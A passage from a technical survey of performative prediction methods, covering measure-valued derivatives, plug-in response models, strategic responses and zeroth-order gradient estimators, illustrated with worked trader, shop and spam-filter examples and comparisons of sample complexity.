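| k | Slope of the risk | Pathwise variance | Score variance, no baseline |
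|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.14 | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| 10 | −0.13 | 0.94 | 0.077 |

The slope of the risk is nearly the same in the two cases. The pathwise variance is about 35 times smaller than the score formula's variance with the broad peak, but about 12 times larger with the narrow peak, because the loss is then nearly flat for most data points and very steep for a few. The score formula uses the value of the loss, which never exceeds 1.

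This matters when an operator replaces a jump with a steep ramp. A steeper ramp brings the smoothed loss closer to the real one, but makes the estimate depend more on the few data points that land on the ramp. Training can also make a loss steeper, so the formula that is better at the start may not be better at the end. Mohamed and colleagues recommend the pathwise formula as the default for continuous problems, and note that a weighted average of the two formulas can be less noisy than either.

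### Measure-valued derivatives

A third kind of estimate uses neither the score nor the slope of the loss. The derivative of a density is positive in some places and negative in others, and the two parts have equal area. One can therefore always write it as a constant times the difference between two densities:

∇_θ p_θ(z) = c(p⁺(z) − p⁻(z))

Multiplying by the loss and integrating gives the distribution term as c times the difference between the average losses under p⁺ and p⁻. Mohamed and colleagues credit Georg Pflug with introducing this measure-valued derivative in 1989, and say it has received little attention in machine learning.

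For a Poisson distribution, differentiating with respect to the mean gives c = 1, with p⁻ the original distribution and p⁺ the same distribution shifted up by one. The shopkeeper can therefore calculate how much one more sale would change each day's loss, and average these changes. At a price of 2, one more sale always lowers the loss by 2. The mean falls by 2 per unit of price, so every day contributes (−2)(−2) = 4, and the estimate has no noise.

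It also gives the right answer in the other problem cases:

| Example | True distribution term | Score | Pathwise | Measure-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader at θ = −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Balances up to a credit limit | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss that jumps at zero | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0 | 0.399 |
| Poisson sales at a price of 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The method takes two evaluations of the loss for every parameter and every sample, which is a lot of computation when there are thousands of parameters. In the breast cancer test, it was about as precise as the pathwise formula. But the score formula did best when Mohamed and colleagues allowed it the same number of loss evaluations and used a running average of past losses as its baseline.

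Someone with few deployments can still make the extra loss evaluations, because they need only a computer and a formula for the loss. It is harder to know the family of distributions. The shopkeeper has to know that sales are Poisson to know that adding one sale is the right comparison, and still has to find out how fast the mean falls as the price rises.

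## Fitting a model of the response and optimising within it

PerfGD estimates how the data respond near the current decision and updates the estimate after every step. An operator can instead estimate the response once, for all decisions, and then use that estimate to optimise the decision on a computer.

In the plug-in approach, the operator deploys a varied set of decisions, fits one model of the distribution map to all the data, and then finds the decision with the lowest risk under that model. Because the fitted model has a known formula, the operator can compute every derivative in the last step, including the distribution term, without further deployments. But if the model is wrong, the decision that minimises risk under it may perform poorly in reality.

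### The two-stage algorithm

Miller and colleagues worked this out for data that shift linearly, so that z = u + µθ. Here µ is an unknown matrix and the distribution of u doesn't depend on the decision. Their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw n decisions at random from a standard normal distribution, deploy each one, and record one data point under it.
2. Regress the data on the decisions by least squares to estimate µ.
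3. Deploy θ = 0 and record n more data points u₁, …, u_n, which contain no response.
4. Find the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(u_j + µ̂θ; θ), where µ̂ is the estimate of µ.

The last step is ordinary optimisation on a fixed dataset, and the pathwise formula gives its gradient.

Suppose the trader in the running example draws 100 decisions uniformly at random between −1 and 1 and records one price under each. Since the loss is linear in the price, the trader only needs to fit a line a + bθ to the prices. The standard errors are 0.10 for a and 0.17 for b. The predicted risk, aθ + bθ², is lowest at −a/(2b), which is −0.25 with a standard error of about 0.033. On average, this error raises the risk by 0.0022, less than 2 per cent of the available gain of 0.125.

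The trader loses far more during the experiment. A random decision in this range has an average risk of 0.67, so the trader loses about 67 over the 100 trials. At a gain of 0.125 per trade, recovering that loss takes more than 500 trades. Halving the range cuts the loss to about 17 but doubles the standard error of the slope.

### Sample efficiency

Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the chosen decision exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times

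(d + m + log(1/δ))/n + 1/(δn)

where m is the number of components in a data point. They assume that the loss is smooth, that u rarely takes extreme values, and that the true risk is strongly convex. Strong convexity bounds the excess risk by a multiple of the squared gradient at the chosen decision. That gradient would be zero if µ̂ were exact and the sample of u unlimited. Errors in µ̂ shrink like √((d + m)/n), and squaring them gives the first term.

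If m is comparable to d, getting within Δ of the minimum therefore takes about d/Δ data points, while general methods that use only loss values take about d²/Δ². For ten components and Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, this is a thousand data points compared with a million.

These figures count data points, and in the first stage each one comes from a new decision. An operator who can deploy only a few decisions could collect many data points under each of d + 1 sufficiently different ones, which is enough to determine a linear shift up to sampling noise. For a shop with ten goods, this means 11 sets of prices in total, while the full method from Hamaguchi and colleagues uses 21 for every step.

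Miller and colleagues compared their two-stage algorithm with two forms of retraining and with a method that estimates the gradient from losses at randomly perturbed decisions. In a regression problem where the prediction rule shifted the outcomes, retraining came close to the optimum when the response was weak (ε = 0.01) and made no progress when it was strong (ε = 100). The two-stage algorithm did about equally well in both cases, while the perturbation method slowed considerably under the strong response.

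They also used a credit-scoring simulator in which applicants alter their features. With a weak response, the two-stage algorithm converged after a few thousand data points, while the perturbation method had not fully converged after a million. With a strong response, the two-stage algorithm lost only a little accuracy, while the perturbation method never achieved better than trivial performance despite extensive tuning. The data in both problems shifted linearly, so these tests show the advantage of a correct model.

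### A straight line fitted to a curved response

Now suppose the mean price is 1 + 2θ − θ², and the trader still fits a straight line. With unlimited data from decisions spread evenly between −1 and 1, least squares replaces θ² by its average, 1/3, so the fitted line is 2/3 + 2θ.

The predicted risk is then 2θ² + (2/3)θ, which is lowest at θ = −0.167. The true risk is θ + 2θ² − θ³, whose slope, 1 + 4θ − 3θ², is zero at θ = −0.215. The trader's decision is therefore off by 0.049, and more data from the same range won't correct it. The trader still gets 95 per cent of the available gain, since the chosen decision has a risk of −0.1065 and the best one −0.1126.

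If the curve bends the other way, with a mean of 1 + 2θ + θ², the fitted line is 4/3 + 2θ and the trader chooses θ = −1/3. This is the true optimum, even though the line fits just as badly as before. The slope of the risk at θ is the mean price plus θ times the slope of the mean, and at −1/3 the line's errors in these two terms cancel.

In the first case, the trader could improve the decision by making a second round of deployments within 0.1 of −0.167. A line fitted to those data gives a decision of −0.2195, which achieves more than 99.9 per cent of the gain. As the range shrinks, the line approaches the tangent to the curve, and the slope of the predicted risk approaches the full gradient. PerfGD works this way, but here too a narrower range makes the estimated slope noisier.

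### How much a wrong model can cost

Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, bound the loss for any model. Suppose the predicted risk is within e of the true risk at every decision. Let θ̂ be the decision with the lowest predicted risk R̂. Then

R(θ̂) ≤ R̂(θ̂) + e ≤ R̂(θ_O) + e ≤ R(θ_O) + 2e

The middle step holds because θ̂ minimises R̂. The error e is at most the sum of a misspecification error and a statistical error. The misspecification error is the largest gap between the true risk and the risk predicted by the model one would fit with unlimited data. The statistical error is the largest gap between the risk predicted by that model and the risk predicted by the model fitted to the actual sample. Only the statistical error shrinks as n grows.

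The bound can be very loose. For the trader's line, the largest gap is 2/3, at the ends of the range, so the bound on the loss is 1.33. The actual loss is 0.006, because the predicted risk is too high by similar amounts at the chosen decision and at the best one.

One of Lin and Zrnic's own examples can go further wrong. A forecast θ between 0 and 1 affects a coin, which comes up 1 with probability 0.5 + µθ + ηθ². The forecaster wants a low squared error and fits the model 0.5 + βθ to evenly spread forecasts. With unlimited data, β comes out as µ + 0.75η. For µ = 0.05 and η = 0.25, this leads to the following results:

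| Method | Forecast | Actual probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (stable point) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.233 |
| Best forecast in the straight-line model | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.225 |
| True optimum | 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The fitted line underestimates how strongly the coin responds near θ = 1, so it misses most of the benefit of an extreme forecast. The forecaster still does better with this model than by retraining.

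If a fraction p of people behave arbitrarily and the model is right about the rest, misspecification adds at most 4Bp to the excess risk, where B is the largest absolute loss. With losses between −1 and 1 and 5 per cent of people behaving arbitrarily, this bound is 0.2.

A model may also leave out a component of the decision that people react to. If the operator varied the components independently, the estimated effects of the other components are still correct, and the error is at most the size of the missing effect. But if a shop always raised the prices of bread and milk together, and the model left out the milk price, the estimated effect of the bread price would include the effect of the milk price.

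### When a wrong model beats no model

For a broad class of models, Lin and Zrnic show that the statistical error falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of data points. They compare this with a bandit algorithm, which tries decisions and narrows the search using the observed losses, without a model of the response. Its excess risk falls as n^(−1/(d+1)) for a decision with d components. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, these rates give 0.01 for the model and 0.43 for the bandit algorithm. The guarantee for a wrong model is therefore better as long as misspecification adds less than about 0.42 to the excess risk.

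This comparison overstates the model's advantage when the risk is convex. In that case, methods that use only loss values get within about d/√n of the minimum, or 0.1 here, so the model does better only if misspecification adds less than about 0.09 to the risk. With enough data, a method that finds the true optimum always reaches a lower risk than one that relies on a wrong model.

Lin and Zrnic tested the plug-in method by adding a quadratic term to a linear shift and fitting only the linear part. The method's risk fell quickly, then levelled off at a value that depended on the size of the quadratic term. PerfGD and the perturbation method improved slowly, and retraining soon settled at a poor decision. PerfGD did badly partly because its estimated slopes were unstable with more than one component.

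They acknowledge that the approach may be of little use to someone who knows almost nothing about the response. A flexible model such as a neural network would reduce misspecification but require more data. They also warn that a coarse model may misrepresent some demographic groups.

*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) considers a learner who has data from one distribution and knows the parameters of the response only to within certain intervals. The paper proves that if the intervals have total length ε, an excess risk of order ε can remain however much of that data the learner collects.

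An operator can also choose a decision that does well even if the model is somewhat wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method by Xue and Sun that minimises the worst-case risk over all distribution maps within a fixed KL divergence of the fitted one. For the trader, a limit of 0.02 on the divergence means the mean price could be up to 0.2 lower than predicted. The trader would then sell 0.2 units instead of 0.25. This earns 0.12 instead of 0.125 if the model is right, and 0.08 instead of 0.075 in the worst case.

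### People who alter their features at a cost

Many response models start from what each person wants. A spammer with original features u who wants a high rating θ·x from the filter might pick x to maximise

θ·x − ‖x − u‖²/(2β)

The second part is the penalty for altering the message. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = u + βθ, a linear shift with one unknown number, β, instead of a whole matrix.

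An operator who knows the average features of spam before the filter was deployed can estimate β from one deployment, even if the filter has a thousand weights. The operator can also use that deployment to check the model, which is wrong if the average moves in any direction other than that of θ.

Lin and Zrnic tested a misspecified model by assuming a quadratic cost when the true cost grew as the change raised to the power 2.5 or 3. With a cubic cost, each feature moves in proportion to the square root of its weight, so the quadratic model overestimates the response to large weights relative to small ones. The plug-in method still converged quickly, but to a suboptimal decision. Results were similar on real credit records with simulated responses, although the plug-in method's accuracy advantage over retraining was smaller.

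If people care only about passing a threshold, those close enough will move just far enough to pass. The operator can then use the number who end up exactly at the threshold to estimate how far people are willing to move. Suppose each unit of score below the threshold originally contained 10 per cent of the population, and 20 per cent now sit at the threshold. People must then be willing to move up to two units. This again requires data from before the deployment. *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (2024) also compares the populations before and after, and estimates people's costs by optimal transport, which finds the least-cost way to turn one distribution into the other.

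### Learning the costs without a formula

*Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2024) does not assume a shape for the costs. In its main example, an employer hires everyone whose test score exceeds θ. Workers can pay to acquire a skill that makes a high score more likely, at a cost that varies from worker to worker. A worker invests if the cost is below the wage times the resulting increase in the chance of being hired.

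For example, let the wage be 1, let unskilled workers' scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let a skilled worker score above θ with probability 1 − θ². The incentive to invest is then

(1 − θ²) − (1 − θ) = θ − θ²

The incentive to invest is zero at θ = 0, where the employer hires everyone, and at θ = 1, where it hires nobody. It is 0.16 at both θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8, so the same share of workers invest at either threshold. An employer who has tried only 0.2 can therefore predict the share who would invest at 0.8.

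The unknown part of the map is the share of workers whose cost is below each incentive. This share can only rise with the incentive, so Bracale and colleagues fit an increasing function to the shares observed at different thresholds. If the employer can't see who is skilled, it can estimate the share from the scores, provided it knows the distribution of scores for skilled workers and for unskilled workers.

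The approach requires the decision to affect the data only through people's choice of action. For example, a skilled worker's scores must have the same distribution at every threshold. The deployed thresholds must also cover a wide enough range of incentives. In the example, trying thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 shows how many workers have costs below 0.16, but not how many more would invest at 0.25, the strongest incentive the employer can give. The assumed benefit needn't be exactly right. As long as the share who invest rises with the assumed incentive, the fitted costs compensate for the error.

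Bracale and colleagues also count the excess risk incurred while experimenting. Their algorithm alternates between trying varied decisions and deploying the best one so far, in rounds that double in length. The total excess risk over M deployments grows at most as M^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. This rate doesn't depend on d, the number of components in θ, because people respond to a single number, the incentive. A comparable worst-case bandit bound is M^((d+1)/(d+2)). With ten components and 10,000 deployments, the average excess risk per deployment is about 0.1 under the first bound and 0.46 under the second, ignoring constants.

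### Outcomes that depend only on the prediction

In other problems, the prediction changes people's outcomes but not their features. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, assume that someone with features x who receives the prediction ŷ has an outcome of 1 with probability p*(x, ŷ). The predictor's outputs for other people don't affect that outcome. The model therefore doesn't cover spammers, who change their features, or schools with too few tutors, where Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that helping one pupil may mean less help for another.

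An operator who knows p* can optimise easily by choosing the best prediction for each person separately. Suppose a school tutors every pupil it predicts will fail, and one pupil would graduate with probability 0.7 if tutored and 0.4 if not. Predicting failure is wrong 70 per cent of the time and predicting success is wrong 60 per cent of the time, so a school that wants accurate predictions will predict success and give no help, while one that wants more graduates will predict failure. Both schools need the same p* and differ only in the loss.

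Kim and Perdomo prove that one fitted predictor can be used for many such losses. They assume the operator has data in which people received predictions at random, but make no assumption about how predictions affect outcomes. The problem then reduces to ordinary supervised learning. The amount of data needed grows polynomially with the number of possible predictions and the desired accuracy, but only logarithmically with the number of losses and candidate decision rules.

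### Learning from predictions that vary

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover the effect of a prediction from data in which people with the same features always get the same prediction. For example, suppose the average outcome for people with feature x and prediction ŷ is x + 0.5ŷ, and the deployed prediction is ŷ = 2x. The average outcome in the data is then 2x, as it would be if predictions had no effect and the feature had twice the effect.

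Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effect can be recovered:

- **Random predictions.** Some institutions already add noise to predictions to protect privacy. The noise has to cover every prediction that a new model might make for the same person.
- **A predictor more complicated than the direct effect of the features.** If the deployed prediction in the example were 2x + x², the average outcome would be 2x + 0.5x². An operator who knows that x itself has a linear effect can attribute the squared term to the prediction, and so recover the 0.5.
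- **Predictions that jump.** If a school tutors pupils whose score is below 50, those at 49 and 51 are nearly alike, but only the first group gets help. Comparing them gives the effect of tutoring near the threshold. Applying it to other pupils requires that the effect of the prediction not depend on the features.

In each case the operator must record the predictions along with the features and outcomes, and fit a model that takes the prediction as an input. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried this on census income data with invented effects. In all three cases, the fitted model remained accurate when a different predictor replaced the original. When none of the conditions held, including the prediction as an input gave worse results than leaving it out.

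Randomisation is the safest of the three conditions because it doesn't depend on the form of the effect, but operators often can't use it. A lender would have to assign interest rates at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently prevents. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) adds that an institution that deploys a model across its whole system often has no control group. The other two conditions rest on assumptions about the form of the effect, and errors in those assumptions matter more the further a new model's predictions are from the old ones. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend using such estimates for small changes to the deployed model and collecting new data along the way.

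## Estimating the gradient from perturbed decisions

The trader could also ignore the density of prices, try two nearby decisions and see which one loses less money. Zeroth-order methods turn comparisons like this into an estimate of the gradient. They use only the values of the loss at the deployed decisions, so they don't need a family of distributions or a response function. However, they need a smooth risk and a lot of data.

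### Noise with a known density

In the simplest version, the operator adds random noise to the decision before deploying it. Let u be a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, and let h set the size of the perturbation. The operator deploys θ′ = θ + hu and records a data point z and its loss.

Now treat θ′ as part of the data. The pair (θ′, z) has density q_θ(θ′) p_θ′(z), where q_θ is the normal density with mean θ and standard deviation h in each component. The unknown factor, p_θ′(z), depends on the decision that was actually deployed but not separately on θ, so it drops out of the score:

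∇_θ log[q_θ(θ′) p_θ′(z)] = ∇_θ log q_θ(θ′) = (θ′ − θ)/h² = u/h

The loss ℓ(z; θ′) doesn't contain θ separately either, so the direct term is zero. The score formula then gives

E[ℓ(z; θ + hu) u/h] = ∇R_h(θ), where R_h(θ) = E[R(θ + hu)]

The operator no longer needs the population's score, which is still unknown, because the formula contains only the score of the operator's own noise. Policy gradients work for the same reason. However, the formula gives the gradient of R_h, the risk averaged over the perturbations, instead of the gradient of R.

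The one-point estimator is ℓ(z; θ + hu) u/h. Suppose the trader uses it at θ = −0.5 with h = 0.05, drawing a new u for every trade. Smoothing only adds the constant 2h² to the trader's quadratic risk, so the estimator's mean is the true gradient, −1. Its variance for a single trade is about 105, so averaging over 20,000 trades gives a standard error of about 0.07.

This works well only because the risk at −0.5 happens to be zero. If the trader also pays the earlier fee of 100 on every trade, the estimator multiplies 100 by u/h each time. The variance rises to about 4 million and the standard error to about 14. Subtracting a baseline of 100 from the loss removes this added variance.

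### Comparing two decisions

The two-point estimator removes any constant automatically, by perturbing the decision in both directions:

[ℓ(z⁺; θ + hu) − ℓ(z⁻; θ − hu)] u/2h

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are data from the two deployments. It has the same average as the one-point estimator.

If the decision has only one component, the perturbation need not be random. Suppose the trader deploys −0.55 and −0.45 and records 10,000 prices at each. The expected losses are 0.055 and −0.045, which give a slope of (−0.045 − 0.055)/0.1 = −1, the full gradient. The loss has variance 0.3025 at −0.55 and 0.2025 at −0.45, so the standard error of the estimated slope is √(0.505/10,000)/0.1, or about 0.07.

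The trader got the same accuracy from these data by assuming normal prices and estimating how their mean moves, because both calculations come to 5.5 times the mean price at −0.55 minus 4.5 times the mean price at −0.45.

Knowing the family helps more when the loss isn't linear in the data. Suppose z has 100 components, each normal with variance 1 and a mean equal to the matching component of θ, and the loss is half the squared distance between z and θ. The operator raises and lowers one component of θ by 0.05 and records 10,000 data points each time. The loss sums over all 100 components, so the comparison includes noise from the 99 that didn't move, and the estimated slope has a standard error of 1. An operator who knows the loss and the normal family, but not how the means respond to θ, can estimate the same slope from the same data with a standard error of about 0.01.

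The two-point estimator works in all the cases where other formulas failed. For the shop with Poisson sales, the pathwise formula missed the response of sales to price because sales jump by whole units. The shop takes in 11.78 on average at a price of 1.9 and 12.18 at a price of 2.1, which gives the correct slope of −2 for the loss. The shopkeeper doesn't have to know that sales follow a Poisson distribution.

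### How large the perturbation should be

When the data distribution is fixed, a smaller perturbation is nearly always better, because both decisions can be evaluated on the same data point and most of the noise cancels. Hikima and Takeda point out that the two decisions can't share a data point when the decision changes the data. The two losses come from separate draws, so their noise doesn't cancel, and dividing their difference by a small perturbation magnifies it.

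To see the trade-off, take the market where the mean price is 1 + 2θ − θ². The risk is θ + 2θ² − θ³, and at θ = −0.5 its slope is −1.75. Comparing the risk at θ + h and θ − h gives a slope that is too low by h². With 10,000 prices per deployment, the errors are:

| h | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0001 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | −0.0025 | 0.07 |
| 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.01 |

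The best step size h here is about 0.14, much larger than one would use to differentiate a known function. As with the paired perturbations of Hamaguchi and colleagues, the best h shrinks only in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of data points, and halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

Someone with a simulator can reduce the variance of the estimate by reusing the simulator's random numbers. In the original running example, if both simulated prices contain the same noise e, the two-point estimate from −0.55 and −0.45 is −1 + e, which has a variance of 1. With separate draws the variance is 50.5. This method doesn't work with real customers, because nobody can make them repeat the same day at a different price.

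### Many components

With several components, the operator can perturb them one at a time, as Hamaguchi and colleagues do when they estimate how a family's parameters move. The alternative is to perturb all of them at once in a random direction. A common choice is a vector s drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, the set of all vectors of length 1. The estimator is then

(d/2h)[ℓ(z⁺; θ + hs) − ℓ(z⁻; θ − hs)] s

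Abraham Flaxman, Adam Kalai and Brendan McMahan proved in 2005 that the one-point version of this estimator on average equals the gradient of a smoothed function, which is the original averaged over a ball of radius h. This is easy to check in one dimension, where the sphere is the points 1 and −1 and the ball is the interval from θ − h to θ + h. Differentiating the average of R over that interval gives [R(θ + h) − R(θ − h)]/(2h), which is the estimator's average.

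Perturbing the decision in one random direction measures the slope only along that direction. The estimator scales up this slope to compensate for the unmeasured directions, so even with no noise in the losses, the squared length of the estimate is on average about d times that of the true gradient. Averaging over N directions divides the variance from the choice of direction by N.

### From the one-point estimator to a retail simulation

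Flaxman and his co-authors studied a player who makes one decision per round and sees only its loss. Ray and co-authors (2022) applied the one-point estimator to data that respond to the decision, in a setting where the distribution also changes over time and the risk is strongly convex. The two-point estimator can't be used there, because the distribution changes before the operator can try a second decision. For example, a shop that tests a higher price in the week before a holiday can't fairly compare it with a lower price tested the week after, because demand will have changed.

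Liu, Li and Wai (2024) designed DFO(λ) for populations that react gradually, and it doesn't require the risk to be convex. After each perturbation, it keeps collecting data so that the population has time to adjust, and it uses every data point. In the simulation on their *Two timescale DFO Poster*, it came close to the optimum. Retraining and a version that didn't wait for the population to adjust both failed to find the optimum, as did a plug-in method, even with 10,000 data points for fitting its model.

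The guarantees for these one-point methods depend on the largest possible size of the loss, which can be huge or unlimited. Hikima and Takeda (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, replace this dependence by adding a baseline b. Their bound on the average squared length of the estimate contains the term

3d(R(θ) − b)²/h²

which vanishes when b equals the current risk. Estimating the risk afresh at every step would take more data. They instead evaluate the current decision's loss on data from the last few deployments, giving more weight to deployments close to the current decision. This costs no new data, but it requires a known loss function. They also prove convergence for a two-point method. Both methods start with wide perturbations and gradually narrow them, since heavy smoothing can remove small false minima.

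The methods were tested on a simulated shop with ten products and forty buyers, each of whom buys at most one item. The typical price of each product came from Japanese supermarket sales records, but the buyers and most of the other numbers were invented. Each method could use 5,000 samples of demand. When each step used a batch of data, the two-point method ended with average profits between 3.9 and 7.8 (in normalised prices) across eight different weeks of records. The one-point method with a baseline did almost as well, at 3.2 to 7.6. Without a baseline, the one-point method lost money in seven of the eight weeks.

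Some of the gap may come from the methods' settings rather than the baseline. The method without a baseline used perturbations of 0.001, while the others started at 0.19, and its initial steps were a hundred times shorter. Small perturbations make a one-point estimate very noisy.

### What ε measures

Papers on zeroth-order methods compare algorithms by the number of data points needed to reach an accuracy ε, which usually means returning a decision where the average squared length of the gradient is at most ε². This ε is unrelated to the sensitivity ε used earlier.

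In the running example the gradient is 4θ + 1, so a gradient of 0.1 puts the trader within 0.025 of the optimum. The risk is then 0.00125 above its minimum, or 1 per cent of the available gain. The small gradient implies a near-optimal decision here because the trader's risk is convex. In general, a small ε guarantees only that the risk is nearly flat at the chosen decision. In the example of the platform that promotes a topic, the risk is −0.25θ² and its gradient is −0.5θ. Every decision within 0.2 of zero therefore has a gradient smaller than 0.1 in size, even though zero is the worst decision.

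Papers also define accuracy differently. Liu, Li and Wai report a rate of ε⁻³, where ε stands for the squared gradient. Hikima and Takeda note that this rate becomes ε⁻⁶ under their own definition. Ray and co-authors measure the distance to the optimum, which makes sense only for problems with a single minimum.

### How many data points it takes

In their 2025 paper on gradient estimators, Hikima and Takeda worked out which perturbations give the best guarantee. Let σ² be the variance of the loss, n the number of data points per step, and H a limit on how fast the curvature of the risk can change. If the operator perturbs one component at a time, the mean squared error of the estimated gradient is at most

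3σ²d²/(h²n) + dH²h⁴/12

If the operator uses a new random direction for every pair of data points, the bound is

6σ²d²/(h²n) + 3H²h⁴ + terms that shrink as the number of directions grows

In each bound, the first part is noise and the second is bias from smoothing. The bias grows with d when the operator perturbs one component at a time, since each component has its own error. It doesn't grow with d when the operator perturbs in random directions, so the perturbations can be larger, which reduces the noise.

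The d²ε⁻⁵ rate follows from making each part of the second bound about ε². Keeping the bias that small requires h of order √ε, and keeping the noise that small then requires n of order d²ε⁻³. Gradient descent takes about ε⁻² steps, so the total is of order d²ε⁻⁵ data points. Perturbing one component at a time takes d^2.5 ε⁻⁵. If the slope of the risk changes smoothly but its curvature may jump, the rate for random directions worsens to d²ε⁻⁶.

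Random directions have the better guarantee only when d is large enough. With the constants above and the best h for each method, perturbing one component at a time has the smaller bound when d is below about 144.

In practice, random directions can do better even when the decision has far fewer components. In a simulated shop with 30 products, random directions earned more than single-component perturbations in five of six weeks, by 10 per cent in one week and about 3 per cent or less in the others. The plain one-point method was worst every week. In a credit-scoring test with 12 weights, which used real applicant records and simulated the applicants' reactions with a formula, perturbing single components did about as well as random directions, with the highest accuracy at 61.5 per cent compared with about 60 per cent for random directions.

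Several other methods have guarantees of the same kind. The last column of this table ignores all constants, so only large differences mean anything:

| Method | Order of data points | For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One- or two-point estimator, one direction per step | d^4.5 ε⁻⁶ | 32 billion |
| Many random directions per step | d²ε⁻⁵ | 10 million |
| Hamaguchi and colleagues, one component at a time | d^2.5 ε⁻⁵ | 32 million |
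| Hamaguchi and colleagues, random directions | d²ε⁻⁵ | 10 million |
| PerfGD | d^1.5 ε⁻⁴, or failure | 320,000 |

PerfGD has the lowest number because its theorem assumes much more.

The method from Hamaguchi and colleagues uses knowledge of the loss and the family of distributions, yet its best proven rate is the same as that of the best zeroth-order method in the table. Both methods compare noisy averages from perturbed deployments, so both face the same trade-off between noise and bias. Knowing the family can greatly reduce the noise, as in the example with 100 components, but this changes the constant, not the rate.

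Nobody has shown that d²ε⁻⁵ is the best possible rate, and it is no longer the best known. When the curvature changes smoothly, the rate falls to d²ε^−4.5, or about 3 million data points in the same example, if the method adds momentum, which averages the gradient estimates from successive steps, and corrects for how far the decision has moved between them. *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2026) studies risks that may have kinks, which the earlier guarantees for decision-dependent data don't cover. *Complexity Guarantees for Zeroth-order Methods via Exponentially-shifted Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) works on weakening the dependence on d.

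All these rates measure the amount of data needed but not the number of deployments. Hikima and Takeda find that, for a fixed amount of data, trying more directions is better than collecting more data in each. Taken literally, this means a new decision for almost every data point, or about 10 million deployments for ten components and ε = 0.1. Perturbing one component at a time takes several times as much data but only about 2,000 deployments, because each deployment can supply tens of thousands of data points. Even 2,000 deployments would take decades for a platform that deploys a few dozen models a year.

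Worst-case rates can be very pessimistic, though. The simulated shop with 30 products made useful progress with 5,000 samples.

### Using a known loss

An operator usually knows the loss function, but most zeroth-order methods make little use of it. They estimate the whole gradient from noisy comparisons, even though one deployment is enough to estimate the direct term accurately.

*Guided Zeroth-Order Methods for Stochastic Non-convex Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Hikima, Sawada and Fujino, 2025) uses the gradient of the known loss to help choose the direction of each update. In the paper's simulations, this achieved lower risks than existing zeroth-order methods. The proven rate is d⁴ε⁻⁶, which is worse than the later rate for plain random directions. But both rates are upper limits on what an algorithm needs, and the later paper has a sharper analysis, so comparing them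 doesn't show whether guidance helps.

### Searching the whole range

Gradient methods can stop at a local minimum that is not the global minimum. To find the best decision overall, an operator has to search the whole range of possible decisions, so the problem resembles a bandit problem with a continuous range of options.

Someone who deploys a decision sees the data it produces, whereas a bandit player sees only the reward of the chosen option. If the loss is known, those data also provide some information about untried decisions. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) exploited this difference from the bandit setting, and Kehrenberg and colleagues stress it.

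Suppose the trader in the running example knows only that the mean price moves by at most 2 per unit of θ. The trader deploys θ = 1 and finds a mean price of 3. For any θ between 0 and 1, the mean price must then be at least 3 − 2(1 − θ) = 1 + 2θ, which is positive. Buying any amount therefore costs more than not trading, so this one deployment rules out every positive decision, which is half of the range.

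A bandit player would learn less from the same deployment. The player would see an average loss of 3 and might know that the risk changes by at most 5 per unit of θ. This rules out only decisions above 0.4.

The algorithm from Jagadeesan and her co-authors repeatedly rules out decisions in this way and concentrates its deployments on those that could still be optimal. It can find the best decision even if the risk has many minima. But the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the dimension, as Hikima and Takeda point out, because each new component multiplies the number of small regions to check. At the bandit rate given earlier, n^(−1/(d+1)), getting within 0.1 of the minimum risk takes about a hundred data points for a decision with one component and a hundred billion for a decision with ten. So the search is useful mainly for decisions with a few components, such as one price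 or one threshold.

### A test on four problems

Hamaguchi and colleagues (July 2026) compared most of these approaches on four synthetic problems, running each method ten times per problem. They tested two forms of retraining, a plug-in method, a zeroth-order method that perturbs one component at a time, PerfGD, and both versions of their own method.

| Problem | Components of θ | Lowest final risk |
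|---|---|---|
| Normal data with a linear shift, squared loss | 5 | Plug-in |
| Direct term of zero at the start | 2 | Zeroth-order |
| Pricing with Poisson sales | 10 | Their cheaper version, practically tied with zeroth-order |
| Spam filter | 10 | Their cheaper version |

**Linear shift.** The plug-in method fits a normal distribution whose mean is linear in θ, which is exactly the right model here. It was the fastest method and beat the less demanding version of Hamaguchi and colleagues' method in all ten runs. Their method came second.

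In the problem with zero direct term described earlier, the risk is x + 0.5y + x² + y²/2. Retraining and PerfGD stayed at the starting point. The plug-in method made some progress and then stalled, because it fitted a straight line to a curved response. If its trial decisions were spread evenly over the range, it would end at x = −1 and y = −0.5, where the true risk is −0.125, compared with −0.375 at the best decision. The zeroth-order method and both versions of Hamaguchi and colleagues' method got close to the optimum.

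The zeroth-order method performed slightly better, probably because this problem suits it. The data have a standard deviation of only 0.001, so comparisons of losses contain almost no noise. The risk is also quadratic, so even wide perturbations cause no bias.

**Pricing.** Mean sales of each of ten goods equaled a constant between 12 and 13, minus twice the good's price. Prices started at their maximum of 5. The best prices are about 3.1 and bring in about 195 in total, compared with about 125 at the start. Whenever sales are positive, the direct term pushes the price up, so retraining stays at 5. PerfGD begins with retraining steps, so it has no price changes to learn from and should stay at 5 too.

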